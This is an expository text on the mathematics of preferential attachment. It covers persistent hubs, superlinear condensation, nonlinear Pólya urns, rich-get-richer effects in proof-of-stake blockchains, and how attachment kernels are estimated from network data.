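Iyer (2024), in *Persistent hubs in CMJ branching processes with independent increments*, widened the class of kernels for which a convergent sum guarantees a persistent hub. Iyer (2026), in *A counter-example to persistence in generalised preferential attachment trees*, showed that convergence does not guarantee a persistent hub for every kernel, although earlier work had suggested it might. The kernel in the counter-example gives enormous weights to long runs of degrees, interrupted by single degrees with weights of only 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum converges, but every node eventually gets stuck while newer nodes overtake it, so the largest degree keeps growing and no node holds the lead permanently. Such a kernel is unlikely to arise in practice, and the counter-example does not affect the result for k^γ.

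In practice, nodes can also die. *Preferential Attachment Trees with Vertex Death* (Lodewijks, 2025) studies a model in which a dead node keeps its links but receives no more, and a node's chance of dying can depend on its degree. If some nodes can survive for ever, a persistent hub can still emerge under a condition similar to the sum above. If every node eventually dies, there is no permanent leader, and the remaining question is whether the best-connected survivor is usually one of the oldest. This second case is probably more realistic for firms and AI agents, since they can fail or be shut down.

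### Leading for ever without holding much

For γ between 1/2 and 1, one node eventually takes the lead in number of links and keeps it forever, but its share of all links still shrinks to zero, faster than under the linear kernel. So if the same firm or agent has topped a ranking for years, we can infer something about how luck accumulates in that contest, but very little about how large the leader's share is.

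A node can have far more links than any other and still hold only a small share of the total. Dey (2026), in *Persistent Hubs and Sharp Asymptotics in Eigenvector Preferential Attachment Trees*, analyses trees in which new nodes attach to existing ones according to eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes whose neighbours also have high scores. This is not a kernel A_k, since two nodes of the same degree can have different scores. A persistent hub emerges with about 0.93 × n^(2/3) links after n arrivals, while the runner-up has about 1.93 × n^(1/3). For a million nodes, that is about 9,300 links for the hub and 190 for the runner-up. The hub has nearly fifty times as many links as the runner-up but less than 1% of all links, and after a billion arrivals its share is less than 0.1%. Most new nodes link elsewhere because the hub's high score raises the scores of its neighbours,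 which are so numerous that together they attract about 60% of new links.

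## The superlinear kernel and condensation onto one node

For γ above 1, the average weight per node keeps rising instead of settling at a constant μ, because one node comes to hold nearly all the weight. The method used for the linear and sublinear kernels therefore fails. Krapivsky and Redner approximated the total weight by that node's own weight, which gives the number of nodes at each low degree in a few lines of algebra.

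### How one node comes to outweigh the rest

Suppose γ = 1.6 and the leader touches a tenth of the links in a network of a million nodes. Its weight is 100,000^1.6, or 100 million. If no other node has more than ten links, the others' weights add up to less than 8 million. The leader then gets more than 92% of new links while holding 10% of the existing ones. Its share of existing links therefore rises, which further increases its share of new ones.

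This example has no sizeable rival to the leader, but Sethuraman and Venkataramani (2017) proved in *On the growth of a superlinear preferential attachment scheme* that one node takes over regardless. Their argument first bounds the total weight. Let K be the leader's degree. A node of degree k has weight k × k^(γ−1), which is at most k × K^(γ−1) because k cannot exceed K. The degrees of all nodes add up to 2t, so the total weight is at most 2tK^(γ−1). The leader's own weight is K^γ, so its chance of getting the next link is at least K/(2t), or half its share of the links. The leader has that same chance under the linear kernel, where its share shrinks, so this bound alone does not prove that one node takes over.

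A better limit comes from counting only the links that nodes gained after they arrived, of which there are about t instead of 2t. For γ between 1 and 2, the total weight is then at most

t(K^(γ−1) + 2γ).

When K is large, the 2γ hardly matters, and the leader's chance of getting the next link is at least about K/t, its full share. At γ = 1.6, a leader with 1,000 links has a chance of at least 95% of K/t. So the leader's share can stall only if nearly all the links that nodes gain after arrival belong to nodes as large as the leader. Such ties don't last, because the larger node gets more than its share of new links. At γ = 1.6, if two nodes have 60% and 40% of the links, the larger one gets about 66% of the new ones.

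Sethuraman and Venkataramani proved that condensation occurs throughout the superlinear range. With probability 1, one node eventually takes the lead permanently, its share of the links tends to 1, and every other node eventually stops gaining links.

### Counting the nodes left behind

When one node has a degree close to t, the total weight is close to t^γ. The rate equation for one-link nodes becomes

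dN_1/dt = 1 − N_1/t^γ.

There are at most about t nodes with one link, so the last term is at most about t^(1−γ), which shrinks to zero. Almost every new node therefore keeps a single link, and N_1 ≈ t.

A one-link node turns into a two-link node when it wins a link from the leader. This happens at a rate of N_1/t^γ, or about t^(1−γ) per arrival. Few two-link nodes go on to gain a third link, so we can ignore those losses. Adding up the gains over t arrivals gives

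N_2 ≈ t^(2−γ)/(2−γ)

for γ below 2. The same step gives the three-link nodes. Two-link nodes gain a third link at a rate of 2^γ N_2/t^γ, which is proportional to t^(2−2γ), so N_3 grows as t^(3−2γ). Each further link costs another factor of t^(γ−1), and in general N_k grows as t^(k−(k−1)γ).

For large enough k, that exponent is negative, and nodes reach degree k so much less often as the network grows that the expected total is finite. For degree m + 1, the exponent is m + 1 − mγ, which is negative when γ is greater than 1 + 1/m. Above that value, only finitely many nodes ever exceed m links, even if the network grows forever.

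Krapivsky and Redner call these thresholds connectivity transitions. They occur at γ = 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, converging to γ = 1. Above 2, only finitely many nodes ever get a second link. Between 3/2 and 2, the number of two-link nodes grows without limit, but only finitely many nodes get a third link. Between 4/3 and 3/2, the number of three-link nodes also grows without limit, and each lower threshold adds the next degree. At γ = 1, the number of nodes of every degree is proportional to the size of the network.

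Exactly at a transition, the count grows as the logarithm of the network's size. At γ = 2, a network of a million nodes has about 14 two-link nodes, and making the network a thousand times larger adds about seven more.

Krapivsky and Redner derived these laws for averages over many histories, replacing the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. Sethuraman and Venkataramani proved that the counts follow the same laws in almost every individual history. They also worked out how much the counts vary from one history to another.

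### A million arrivals at γ = 1.6

The exponent 1.6 lies between the transitions at 3/2 and 2, so nodes with two links keep accumulating, while nodes with more than two do not. After a million arrivals, the formula for N_2 gives 1,000,000^0.4/0.4, or about 630 nodes with two links. Sethuraman and Venkataramani's result gives a standard deviation of about 25.

The rate equation poorly predicts the number of nodes with three or more links, because many of them got their third link early, when the leader was still small. A rough estimate is a dozen such nodes besides the leader. Only two or three more will ever reach three links, however large the network becomes. One of the dozen may have nearly become the leader early on and still have hundreds of links.

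Nearly all the other nodes have one link, and almost every one of those links goes to the leader. The leader has over 999,000 links, and about one new link in 4,000 goes to a different node. After a billion arrivals, that fraction will fall to about one in 250,000.

The leader's degree, the number of one-link nodes and the number of two-link nodes vary together. If a new link goes to a one-link node instead of the leader, the network has one more two-link node and one fewer one-link node, and the leader has one fewer link. Sethuraman and Venkataramani found that in large networks with γ of 2 or less, the three quantities vary by the same amount and are perfectly correlated, positively between the leader's degree and the number of one-link nodes, and negatively between each of these and the number of two-link nodes. A network with 25 more two-link nodes than average thus has a leader with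 about 25 fewer links than average.

The table compares this case with the earlier ones. All the counts are approximate, and every column except the last is for a million arrivals.

| γ | Nodes with one link | Nodes with two links | Largest degree | Leader's share of links | Largest degree after a billion arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 20 | 0.002% | 30 |
| 1/2 | 570,000 | 208,000 | 48 | 0.005% | 96 |
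| 1 | 667,000 | 167,000 | 1,400 | 0.14% | 44,700 |
| 1.6 | 999,400 | 630 | over 999,000 | 99.9% | all but about 10,000 of the links |

The number of one-link nodes rises steadily down the table, while the number of two-link nodes falls slowly at first and then sharply. In the first three rows, nodes average about two links, and many are close to that average. In the last row the average is still two, but almost no nodes have two links.

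An exponent only slightly above 1 would not produce a network like the one in the last row at this size. At γ = 1.1, the formulas for N_2, N_3 and N_4 predict so many nodes that their links would add up to more than the network has, because the formulas assume that the leader already dominates, and after a million arrivals it doesn't. The ratio of two-link to one-link nodes measures how far condensation has gone. At γ = 1.6 it drops to 1% after about 10,000 arrivals. At γ = 1.1, reaching 1% takes about 3 × 10^20 arrivals, more than any real network will ever have. A network with a slightly superlinear kernel can therefore grow for a very long time without a monopoly, just as one with a slightly sublinear kernel can keep producing sizeable hubs.

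### When the first node takes every link

For γ above 2, one node can win every single link. Krapivsky and Redner call such a node a "bible". To find its probability, start with two linked nodes and follow one of them. Once it has N links, there are N other nodes with one link each, so its chance of getting the next link is

N^γ/(N^γ + N) = 1/(1 + N^(1−γ)).

The chance that it gets all of them is the product of these fractions for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

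At γ = 2, the fractions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The product of the first N is 1/(N + 1), which tends to zero, so some other node will eventually get a link. At γ = 3, the fractions are 1/2, 4/5, 9/10, 16/17 and so on. They approach 1 quickly enough for the product to stay above zero, and a formula of Euler's gives its exact value, π/sinh π, or about 0.27. The two starting nodes are interchangeable, so the chance that one or the other takes every link is twice that, about 0.54.

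The probability that a given starting node receives every link is about 0.11 at γ = 2.5 and 0.41 at γ = 4. It can never exceed 1/2, because the third node to arrive chooses between two identical nodes with equal probability at any γ. When γ > 2 and no node receives every link, the dominant node still misses only a finite number of links, however long the network grows.

### A clock for every node

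Oliveira and Spencer (2005), in *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment*, gave the first rigorous proof that a single node wins. They gave each node a random clock, and the node gains a new link each time its clock ticks. This is the same method as the alarms described earlier for sublinear kernels, and mathematicians had developed it for contests between a fixed number of competitors.

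Since a node of degree k waits 1/A_k on average for its next link, the average time it needs to gain infinitely many is

1/A_1 + 1/A_2 + 1/A_3 + ...

Under the linear kernel, this sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. A node needs about 14 units of time to gain a million links, and its number of links stays finite at any finite time. At γ = 1.6 the sum converges to about 2.29. The waits shrink so fast that the node gains infinitely many links within a finite time, called its explosion time. When the node gains its millionth link, the explosion is on average only 0.0004 units away.

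Every node has an explosion time, and the node that explodes first wins. At that moment it has infinitely many links and every other node has finitely many. The probability of a tie is zero because the explosion times are continuous random variables. The other nodes' clocks would explode later, but the network's entire infinite history is over by then. *On the largest common subtree of uniform attachment trees* (2026) notes that nothing in the network corresponds to clock time after the first explosion.

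The difficult part of the proof concerns new nodes. They keep starting new clocks, so the network might instead become infinite through an endless chain in which each node links to the one before and none gains infinitely many links. Oliveira and Spencer rule this out by estimating how much time a new node has to gain links. If it links to a node with i links, it has about i^(1−γ)/(γ − 1) units of time before that node explodes. At γ = 1.6 and i = 1,000, that is 0.026 units, while the wait for a first link averages one unit. The new node therefore has about a 2.6% chance of gaining even one link in that time, and about a one in a thousand chance of gaining two.

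In general, the chance of gaining m links in the time left is proportional to i^(−m(γ−1)). The sum over all i is finite when m(γ − 1) > 1, or γ > 1 + 1/m, the same condition as for the connectivity transitions. Oliveira and Spencer prove more than Krapivsky and Redner claimed, because they count all of a node's descendants, meaning the nodes that link to it, the nodes that link to those, and so on. They show that when γ > 1 + 1/m, only finitely many nodes ever have m or more descendants. An endless chain would contain infinitely many such nodes, so the tree can't have one. An infinite tree with no endless chain must contain a node with infinitely many links, which is the winner.

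Their main theorem describes the network that remains after infinitely many arrivals. Let m be the smallest whole number for which γ exceeds 1 + 1/m. One node, the hub, has infinitely many links, and infinitely many copies of every possible tree with up to m nodes hang from it. The rest of the network is a finite cluster left over from the early competition between nodes. At γ = 1.6, m is 2, so the hub has infinitely many neighbours with no other link and infinitely many with exactly one other link. At γ = 1.4, m is 3, so infinitely many trees of three nodes also hang from the hub.

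### The convergence test

The argument with clocks depends much more on the sum of 1/A_k than on the particular form k^γ, which suggests a general test. If the sum converges, one node gains infinitely many links while all others stop growing. If it diverges, every node keeps gaining links.

For powers of k, the sum converges exactly when γ is greater than 1. It also converges for k(ln k)², which grows only slightly faster than k, but diverges for k ln k. In *A star is born*, Lodewijks (2024) proved that one node wins under a wide range of such barely superlinear kernels, including some whose weights dip sharply at certain degrees.

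The other half of the test is less secure. Galganov and Ilienko (2026), in *Explosion and non-explosion in pure birth Crump-Mode-Jagers branching processes*, showed that for kernels without violent swings, a convergent sum is very close to being necessary for explosion. They also built a kernel with a divergent sum under which the network still explodes. Iyer's counter-example to permanent leadership modifies this kernel but keeps its long runs of enormous weights interrupted by very small ones. When a node gets stuck at a very small weight, one of its descendants reaches a higher degree. The result is the endless chain that Oliveira and Spencer excluded for powers of k, and no node has infinitely many links. Galganov and Ilienko could not find an example in which the weights only rise with degree, so the test is probably reliable for any kernel that might be inferred from measurements.

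However, a divergent sum does not guarantee that the leader's share stays small. The sum diverges for the kernel k ln(k + 1), for example. In a network of a million nodes, a leader with nearly all the links would have a weight of about 14 million, and the other nodes, with one link each, would have a combined weight of about 0.7 million. The leader would miss about one new link in twenty, and this fraction would fall slowly as the network grew. By this rough argument, the leader's share still tends to 1, although every other node keeps gaining links. A convergent sum means that the rivals eventually stop growing, which is a stricter condition than condensation.

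### Who wins

The nodes in the model differ only in when they arrive and how many links they have. The winner is therefore no better than the others, and is usually an early node that had some luck.

When γ = 3, the first two nodes are equal until the third links to one of them at random. That node then has a 54% chance of getting all later links. The other node was equally likely to gain this advantage.

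Arriving early helps because later nodes run out of time. Suppose the leader already holds nearly all the links when a newcomer arrives. To win, the newcomer must complete its infinite sequence of waits in the short time before the leader explodes. The clock argument implies that the chance of this falls roughly exponentially with the number of links the leader has. Early links therefore matter even more than under the linear kernel, because they determine which node gets almost all the links rather than which becomes a somewhat larger hub.

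Oliveira and Spencer proved that any node in any finite network has some chance of becoming the winner. Even a node with one link has a tiny chance of beating a leader with a thousand, so the state of a network at a given moment does not fully determine which node wins.

Condensation can also occur because nodes differ in quality. In Bianconi and Barabási's fitness model, a node's weight is its degree multiplied by a fixed quality, and for some distributions of quality, a lasting share of the links gathers on the best nodes even though the kernel is linear in degree. If the process were rerun with the same nodes, the same high-quality ones would tend to win, whereas with a superlinear kernel and identical nodes, the winner could easily be different.

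If nodes differ in quality, that difference can still matter under a superlinear kernel. Suppose a newcomer attracts links q times as readily as the leader would at the same degree, so that its clock runs q times as fast. At γ = 1.6, q must be about 90 for the newcomer to explode as soon as the leader on average if the leader already has 1,000 links, and about 5,500 if the leader has a million. A modest advantage in quality can decide which of the first few nodes wins, but a later newcomer needs a much larger one.

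But if quality has no upper limit, a newcomer good enough to overtake the leader may eventually arrive, followed by an even better one. Lodewijks worked out when this happens for kernels of about k(ln k)^σ, multiplied by each node's quality. When σ is greater than 1, the sum of the kernel's reciprocals converges, so one node always wins if the nodes are identical. If quality follows an exponential distribution, one node still wins for σ above 2. For σ between 1 and 2, no node wins, because exceptional newcomers keep arriving soon enough to overtake the leader, and every node's degree eventually stops growing.

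## What the same kernels do when no newcomers arrive

In a closed group, each new unit goes to one of the existing competitors, with probability proportional to k^γ as before. Oliveira and Spencer describe this as the growth model with new links but no new nodes. Mathematicians call it a nonlinear Pólya urn, or "balls in bins with feedback". The exponent γ = 1 still separates equality from monopoly, but the linear kernel behaves quite differently than it does when newcomers arrive.

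### A lead of two to one

If A has 200 units and B has 100, A gains on average 2^γ units for every unit B gains. At γ = 1, A gains two, which preserves the ratio between them. At γ = 1/2, A gains about 1.4, so the ratio shrinks, and at γ = 2, A gains four, so the ratio grows.

In *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher describe the typical path with the equation dy/dx = (y/x)^γ, where A holds y units and B holds x. At γ = 1, y/x stays constant. At any other γ, y^(1−γ) − x^(1−γ) stays constant. When A and B together hold 30,000 units, A has 52% of them at γ = 1/2, 67% at γ = 1 and 99% at γ = 2.

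For γ above 1, the equation also predicts how many units B ends up with. At γ = 2, the constant is 1/x − 1/y = 1/200, so x approaches 200 as y grows without limit. B therefore gains only about 100 more units, however long the contest lasts. When Drinea and colleagues calculated the exact distribution after a million units, B held 201 on average and 195 most often. At γ = 1.5, the equation predicts that B stops at about 1,165.

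The equation ignores chance, which matters when holdings are small or nearly equal. Oliveira, in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, credits the full classification to Khanin and Khanin, who studied the process as a model of how neurons grow. If γ is above 1, one competitor receives all but finitely many units, with probability 1. If γ is above 1/2 but at most 1, every competitor keeps gaining units, but one eventually takes a permanent lead. If γ is 1/2 or less, the leader keeps changing. The thresholds come from the same two sums, of 1/A_k and 1/A_k², that matter in growing networks. Drinea and colleagues proved that the shares also approach equality for every γ below 1. Their results for two competitors extend to larger groups, because the units that go to any pair divide between those two as if nobody else were competing.

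Even in the sublinear range, a lead can last a long time. Oliveira worked out how long a competitor that starts with, say, 40% of the units takes to overtake its rival when γ is 1/2 or less. This time grows as the cube of the initial number of units at γ = 1/4, and exponentially at γ = 1/2. The shares become nearly equal long before the lead changes.

Because no newcomers bring their own endowments, the superlinear winner ends up with nearly all the units instead of about half. It can also take every later unit at a lower exponent than in a growing network. If two competitors start with one unit each, the chance that a given one wins every later unit is the product of k^γ/(k^γ + 1) over k = 1, 2, 3, .... This is about 0.27 at γ = 2, while a growing network reaches the same chance only at γ = 3. The exponents differ because the single rival in a closed pair has weight 1, while a network leader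 with k links faces k one-link nodes with a combined weight of k.

### The linear kernel without its power law

At γ = 1, a competitor's chance of getting the next unit equals its share of the existing ones. Two competitors with one unit each are equally likely to get the third unit. Whoever gets it has a 2/3 chance of getting the fourth, so after four units the splits 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 each have probability 1/3. In general, the n − 1 possible splits of n units are equally likely. Each competitor's share settles in the long run, and it is as likely to settle near 3% as near 50%.

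The shares settle because each new unit is a smaller fraction of the total than the one before. The hundredth unit can move a share by at most one percentage point, and the millionth by at most a ten-thousandth of a point. Early luck therefore has a permanent effect, which the process neither corrects nor magnifies later.

With more than two competitors, every way of dividing the units is still equally likely if all start with one. Each competitor's holding then follows a roughly exponential distribution, without a power-law tail. In a group of a million, the leader holds on average about 14 times the mean, whereas the largest hub in a growing linear network of a million nodes has about 700 times the mean degree. The growing network has a power law because it mixes old and young nodes, while all competitors in a closed group are the same age.

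A power law does appear among the losers when γ is above 1. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (Forbes, 2023) found in simulations that the chance of a loser ending up with more than k units falls as k^(−(γ−1)), which extends a result of Oliveira's to larger groups. The clock argument for superlinear kernels provides a possible explanation. A loser reaches k units only if its explosion time follows the winner's by less than the time a competitor with k units still needs to explode, and that time shrinks as k^(1−γ). At γ = 2, a loser is about a tenth as likely to pass 1,000 units as to pass 100, so a loser can become very large before it stalls.

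The random split at γ = 1 also depends on everyone drawing from one common pool. Benaïm, Benjamini and colleagues (2012), in *A generalized Pólya's urn with graph based interactions*, studied competitors who contest units in pairs, with one unit going to each pair at every step. The shares become equal for every γ up to and including 1 if every competitor belongs to the same number of pairs and the competitors cannot be divided into two groups that only face each other. In the simplest case, three competitors all face each other. Suppose that γ = 1 and one competitor holds half of the units while the others hold a quarter each. The leader wins each of its two contests with probability 2/3, so it gains an average of 4/3 of a unit out of every three, or 44%. Its share tends to fall because one of the three units always goes to the contest between the other two.

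### A race from 5,050 units against 4,950

For any γ above 1/2, the clock argument shows how much a small lead helps, such as a lead of 100 units when two competitors hold 10,000 between them.

Let N be the total and L the lead. A competitor with j units waits 1/j^γ on average for its next one. To reach the level that the leader has now, the trailing competitor needs L more units, and each takes about (N/2)^(−γ). It is therefore late by

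L(N/2)^(−γ)

on average. From that level onwards both face the same sequence of average waits, so only luck can make up the delay. The variance of one competitor's remaining waits is the sum of 1/j^(2γ) from N/2 upwards, or about (N/2)^(1−2γ)/(2γ − 1), and for the difference between two competitors it is twice that. Dividing the delay by the square root of this variance gives L√((2γ − 1)/N). Since a sum of many small independent waits is close to normally distributed, the chance that the leader finishes ahead is about

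Φ(L√((2γ − 1)/N)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. In this race L/√N is exactly 1, so the chance is Φ(1), or 84%, at γ = 1 and Φ(√3), or 96%, at γ = 2.

If the two competitors ever draw level, each then has an even chance of finishing ahead, so the trailing competitor is twice as likely to draw level as to finish ahead. The chance that the leader is never caught is therefore one minus twice the trailing competitor's chance of finishing ahead.

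| γ | Leader finishes ahead | Leader is never caught | Winner's eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 76% | 52% | tends to half |
| 1 | 84% | 68% | usually 50% to 51.5% |
| 3/2 | 92% | 84% | tends to everything |
| 2 | 96% | 92% | tends to everything |

A competitor's chance of winning changes only moderately from γ = 1 to γ = 2, but the winner's share of the stream rises from roughly the half that both competitors already have to all of it. A competitor that didn't know γ could therefore infer little from its chance of winning about how much it would win.

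*A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes* (Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer, 2004) derives the formula for γ above 1. An earlier draft of the paper, by Mitzenmacher and Spencer, checks it against exact calculations for races with only 200 units. With 105 units against 95, the leader's chance at γ = 1.5 is 84.2% by calculation and 84.1% by the formula, and at γ = 2 both give 89.0%. Oliveira later extended the result down to γ = 1/2, but the scale in his printed theorem is too large by a factor of √2 and would make the leader's chance 76% in the linear case, γ = 1. The exact solution for that case gives 84%, because the leader's final share has a mean of 50.5% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point, which puts an even split one standard deviation below the mean.

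The same percentage lead makes a win much more likely later in a race, because the chance of winning depends on the lead relative to √N. For γ = 2, Mitzenmacher and Spencer give a competitor with 50.5% of the units a 60% chance of winning when it holds 101 of 200, and a 96% chance when it holds 5,050 of 10,000. At a million units, the same percentage makes a win practically certain.

The leader takes a long time to win everything, though. Along the typical path at γ = 2, its share rises from 50.5% to only 55% while the total grows tenfold. It reaches 81% after a hundredfold increase and 98% after a thousandfold one. The loser stops at around 250,000 units, fifty times what it started with. After the first tenfold increase, both competitors are still growing and similar in size, even though the outcome is already nearly certain.

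### Better products and lock-in

So far the competitors have differed only in their holdings. In *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, Jiang, Figueiredo and colleagues multiply each competitor's weight by a fixed quality. If γ is 1 or less, the better of two competitors always ends up ahead, whatever lead the other had. If γ is above 1, the worse one can take everything.

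Suppose one competitor is 10% better. At γ = 1/2, the typical path leads to a stable split of about 55% to 45%. At γ = 1, the better competitor's share tends to 1, so the random but permanent split described above requires exactly equal quality. This happens so slowly that, from an equal start, the better competitor has only about two thirds of the units after the total has grown a thousandfold. At γ = 2, the worse competitor keeps gaining share on the typical path once it has more than 52.4% of the units, because its lead then outweighs its lower quality.

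Differences in quality can prolong a superlinear contest. When the competitors have equal quality, the chance that the last tie comes after step t falls as t^(1/2−γ). At γ = 2, a hundredfold increase in t therefore reduces this chance by a factor of 1,000, compared with only 100 when quality is unequal. The worse competitor can stay slightly ahead for a long time without the contest being decided, and if the better one eventually pulls ahead, the two must tie first.

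The economist Brian Arthur had reached a similar conclusion about technologies. In the papers collected as *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), he argued that when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, a few chance early adoptions can decide which of several competing technologies a market ends up with. The market is then "locked in", possibly to an inferior one. Drinea and colleagues mention the usual examples of VHS, which beat Betamax in home video thanks to early adoption although many people thought Betamax technically better, and the QWERTY keyboard, whose survival some economists explain in the same way.

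Such cases illustrate lock-in but are weak evidence for a superlinear kernel. Each market has only one history, and even under a linear kernel, one of two equally good competitors that start with one unit each ends up with at least 90% of the market in a fifth of histories. A leader's share that keeps rising long after the market has become large would be stronger evidence, provided that the leader's product isn't better.

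Drinea and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's law, that the value of a communication network grows roughly as the square of its number of users, because n users can form about n² pairs. But someone who joins a network of n users gains n possible contacts, so if newcomers chose between networks in proportion to that number, the kernel would be linear. γ = 2 requires a further assumption about how strongly people respond to differences in the number of possible contacts.

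### Newcomers who arrive only sometimes

Real groups often admit new members, but not with every unit. Oliveira and Spencer describe a model by Chung, Handjani and Jungreis that covers the range between closed groups and those that gain a member with every unit. At each step, a newcomer arrives with probability q, bringing one unit. Otherwise, the existing competitors compete for a unit in the usual way. At q = 0 the group is closed, and at q = 1/2 newcomers bring half of all units, as in the basic growing network.

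Under the linear kernel, the rate equation gives a power law with tail exponent

ν = 1 + 1/(1 − q)

for every q strictly between 0 and 1. This is the exponent of the redirection model with r = 1 − q. At q = 1/2 it is 3, and as newcomers become rarer it approaches 2, so the tail gets heavier right up to the point where the arrivals stop and the power law disappears.

The jump at q = 0 is less abrupt in practice than it looks. An established competitor wins the next unit with probability (1 − q) times its share, so on average its share falls as t^(−q). When the total grows a millionfold, the competitor keeps on average a thousandth of its share if q = 1/2 and 87% if q = 1/100. A group that admits one newcomer per hundred units therefore behaves like a closed group for longer than most contests last, and its founders' positions change little even though the sizes of later entrants follow a power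 law.

With a superlinear kernel, even when newcomers are rare, they get stuck at a few units. The dominant competitor wins nearly every contested unit, so its share of all units tends to 1 − q. Oliveira and Spencer note that the model has connectivity transitions like those of the growing network.

### Proof of stake, a linear kernel by design

Cryptocurrencies are real resource systems whose designers choose the kernel. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions to which participants add one block at a time, and whoever adds a block usually gets new coins as a reward. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, participants race to solve a puzzle, so their chance of winning depends on their computing power. Under proof of stake, the protocol picks a participant at random, with probability proportional to the coins that participant has staked. The reward adds to the winner's stake and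 so raises their chance of being picked again, as in a Pólya urn with γ = 1.

Critics object that this makes the rich richer, and *Trading and wealth evolution in the Proof of Stake protocol* (2023) calls such an effect a fundamental violation of what blockchains are for. On average, however, it doesn't happen. Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, show this in one line of algebra. Suppose a participant has a share v of a total stake S, and the next reward is R coins. With probability v its share becomes (vS + R)/(S + R), and otherwise it becomes vS/(S + R). The average of the two is

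[v(vS + R) + (1 − v)vS]/(S + R) = v(S + R)/(S + R) = v.

A larger holder wins more rewards, but only in proportion to what it already has, so each holder's expected share stays constant whatever the size of the reward.

Actual shares can still end up far from v. For a constant reward, the formulas of Fanti and colleagues imply that the variance of the final share approaches

v(1 − v) × R/(S₀ + R),

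where S₀ is the total stake at the start. The spread thus depends on how large one reward is relative to the initial pool. Fanti and colleagues take Bitcoin's early figures as an extreme example, with an initial pool of 50 coins and a reward of 50 coins per block. If those rewards had gone out under proof of stake, a participant with a third of the initial coins would have ended up with less than 10% in about 39% of histories and with more than 90% in about 9%, by the limiting distribution that they give. With an initial pool a thousand times the reward, the standard deviation of its final share would be 1.5 percentage points instead of 33.

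The size of the initial pool also explains why Roşu and Saleh reached a more reassuring conclusion. *Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* (Tang, 2022) reports their proof that when the initial pool is large, the final shares of large holders stay close to the initial ones. It also examines smaller holders in the same model. A holder that starts with coins worth exactly one reward has a 14% chance of at least doubling its share and a 39% chance of ending with half or less. If a holder starts with much less than one reward, its share almost always shrinks to nearly nothing, though a few rare winners keep the average constant. The linear kernel therefore keeps the expected share constant for all holders, but small holders' shares vary much more relative to their starting size.

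Small holders can reduce that risk by forming stake pools, which share each reward among their members. A participant with 1% of the stake who joins a pool with 50% cuts the variance of their share by a factor of 99, according to Fanti and colleagues' formula.

The timing of rewards also matters. Fanti and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of blocks and a fixed total reward, shares spread least when each reward is the same fraction of the existing coins. In the Bitcoin example, over 1,000 blocks, this cuts the variance to about a tenth of what constant rewards give. But Tang proved that if such rewards continue forever, one holder eventually owns everything. Shares settle under constant rewards because each reward moves them less than the last, while rewards that grow with the total keep their effect. Since the expected share is constant, each holder's chance of ending up with everything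 equals its initial share. A linear kernel can therefore produce a monopoly without any advantage to size if the rewards keep growing in proportion to the total.

These results depend on the assumptions that participants follow the protocol, stake all their coins and reinvest every reward, and that nobody joins, leaves or trades. Reinvestment is realistic, since many protocols do it automatically, and Roşu and Saleh showed that under certain risk-neutral conditions investors have no reason to trade. Assuming that everyone follows the protocol is a stronger assumption. Fanti and colleagues simulated a participant that withholds its blocks and releases them later to displace other participants' blocks, and found that compounding makes this strategy more profitable than it is under proof of work. Tang also let new investors join over time and found that the initial holders' shares become diluted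 if rewards decline quickly enough.

A designer could choose γ = 1/2 to favour small holders, but a protocol assigns weight to accounts rather than people, so large holders could gain weight by splitting their coins. With this square-root kernel, a holder with 100 coins in one account has weight 10, but the same coins in 100 accounts have a combined weight of 100. With γ = 2, holders gain by merging their accounts instead. Only the linear kernel gives a holder the same chance however it divides its coins. Anyone who wants a sublinear kernel to hold among real competitors therefore needs a way to identify who is behind each account.

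## How a kernel is measured, and what human networks show

The designers of a proof-of-stake protocol set γ in its rules, but researchers studying citations, friendships or payments have to infer it from what people did. A network's degree distribution is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is poor evidence about the kernel because processes with different kernels can produce nearly the same distribution.

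### Different kernels, similar tails

Suppose newcomers ignore popularity and choose nodes in proportion to their quality. A node three times as good then gets links three times as fast, whatever its degree, so γ = 0. If quality follows a power law, degrees will have a power-law tail too.

Ageing has the opposite effect. If nodes attract fewer new links as they get older, the early leaders stop extending their lead, and a linear kernel can produce the thin-tailed degree distribution we would expect from a sublinear kernel.

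A third possibility is random proportional growth, in which each node's total changes by a random percentage every year. After many years the total is a product of many random factors, so its logarithm is a sum of many random terms and follows a bell curve, which makes the total log-normally distributed. Redner (2005), in *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review*, compares this distribution to the sizes of the fragments left after repeatedly hammering a rock. Over a limited range, a log-normal tail can easily look like a power law. A small change to the process produces a true power law, a result that Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013), in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*, credit to Champernowne's work on incomes.

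Random proportional growth and a linear kernel are hard to tell apart even with good data on growth, because both make a node's average gain proportional to its size. But their fluctuations differ. If links arrive one at a time under a linear kernel, an expected gain of 100 links typically varies by about 10, and an expected gain of 10,000 by about 100. The fluctuation therefore falls from 10% of the expected gain to 1%. Under random proportional growth, this percentage is the same for large and small nodes.

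Most estimation methods need at least two snapshots of a network. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2021), in *Nonparametric estimation of the preferential attachment function from one network snapshot*, used only one, and found sublinear kernels in all three networks they tried. But many histories can lead to the same snapshot, so a method like this has to make assumptions about how the network grew. You can't tell from the degrees alone if those assumptions are wrong, for example because nodes differ in quality.

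### From counts to an exponent

It is much better to measure a kernel from a record of which node received each new link and how many links every node had at that moment. Suppose such a record shows 99 new links arriving in a network of 710 nodes, each with degree 1, 4 or 16.

| Degree, k | Nodes with that degree | New links they received | New links per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 60 | 0.10 |
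| 4 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

The one-link nodes received most of the links only because there were so many of them. The rate per node triples each time the degree quadruples, so if A_k = k^γ, then 4^γ = 3 and γ = ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79.

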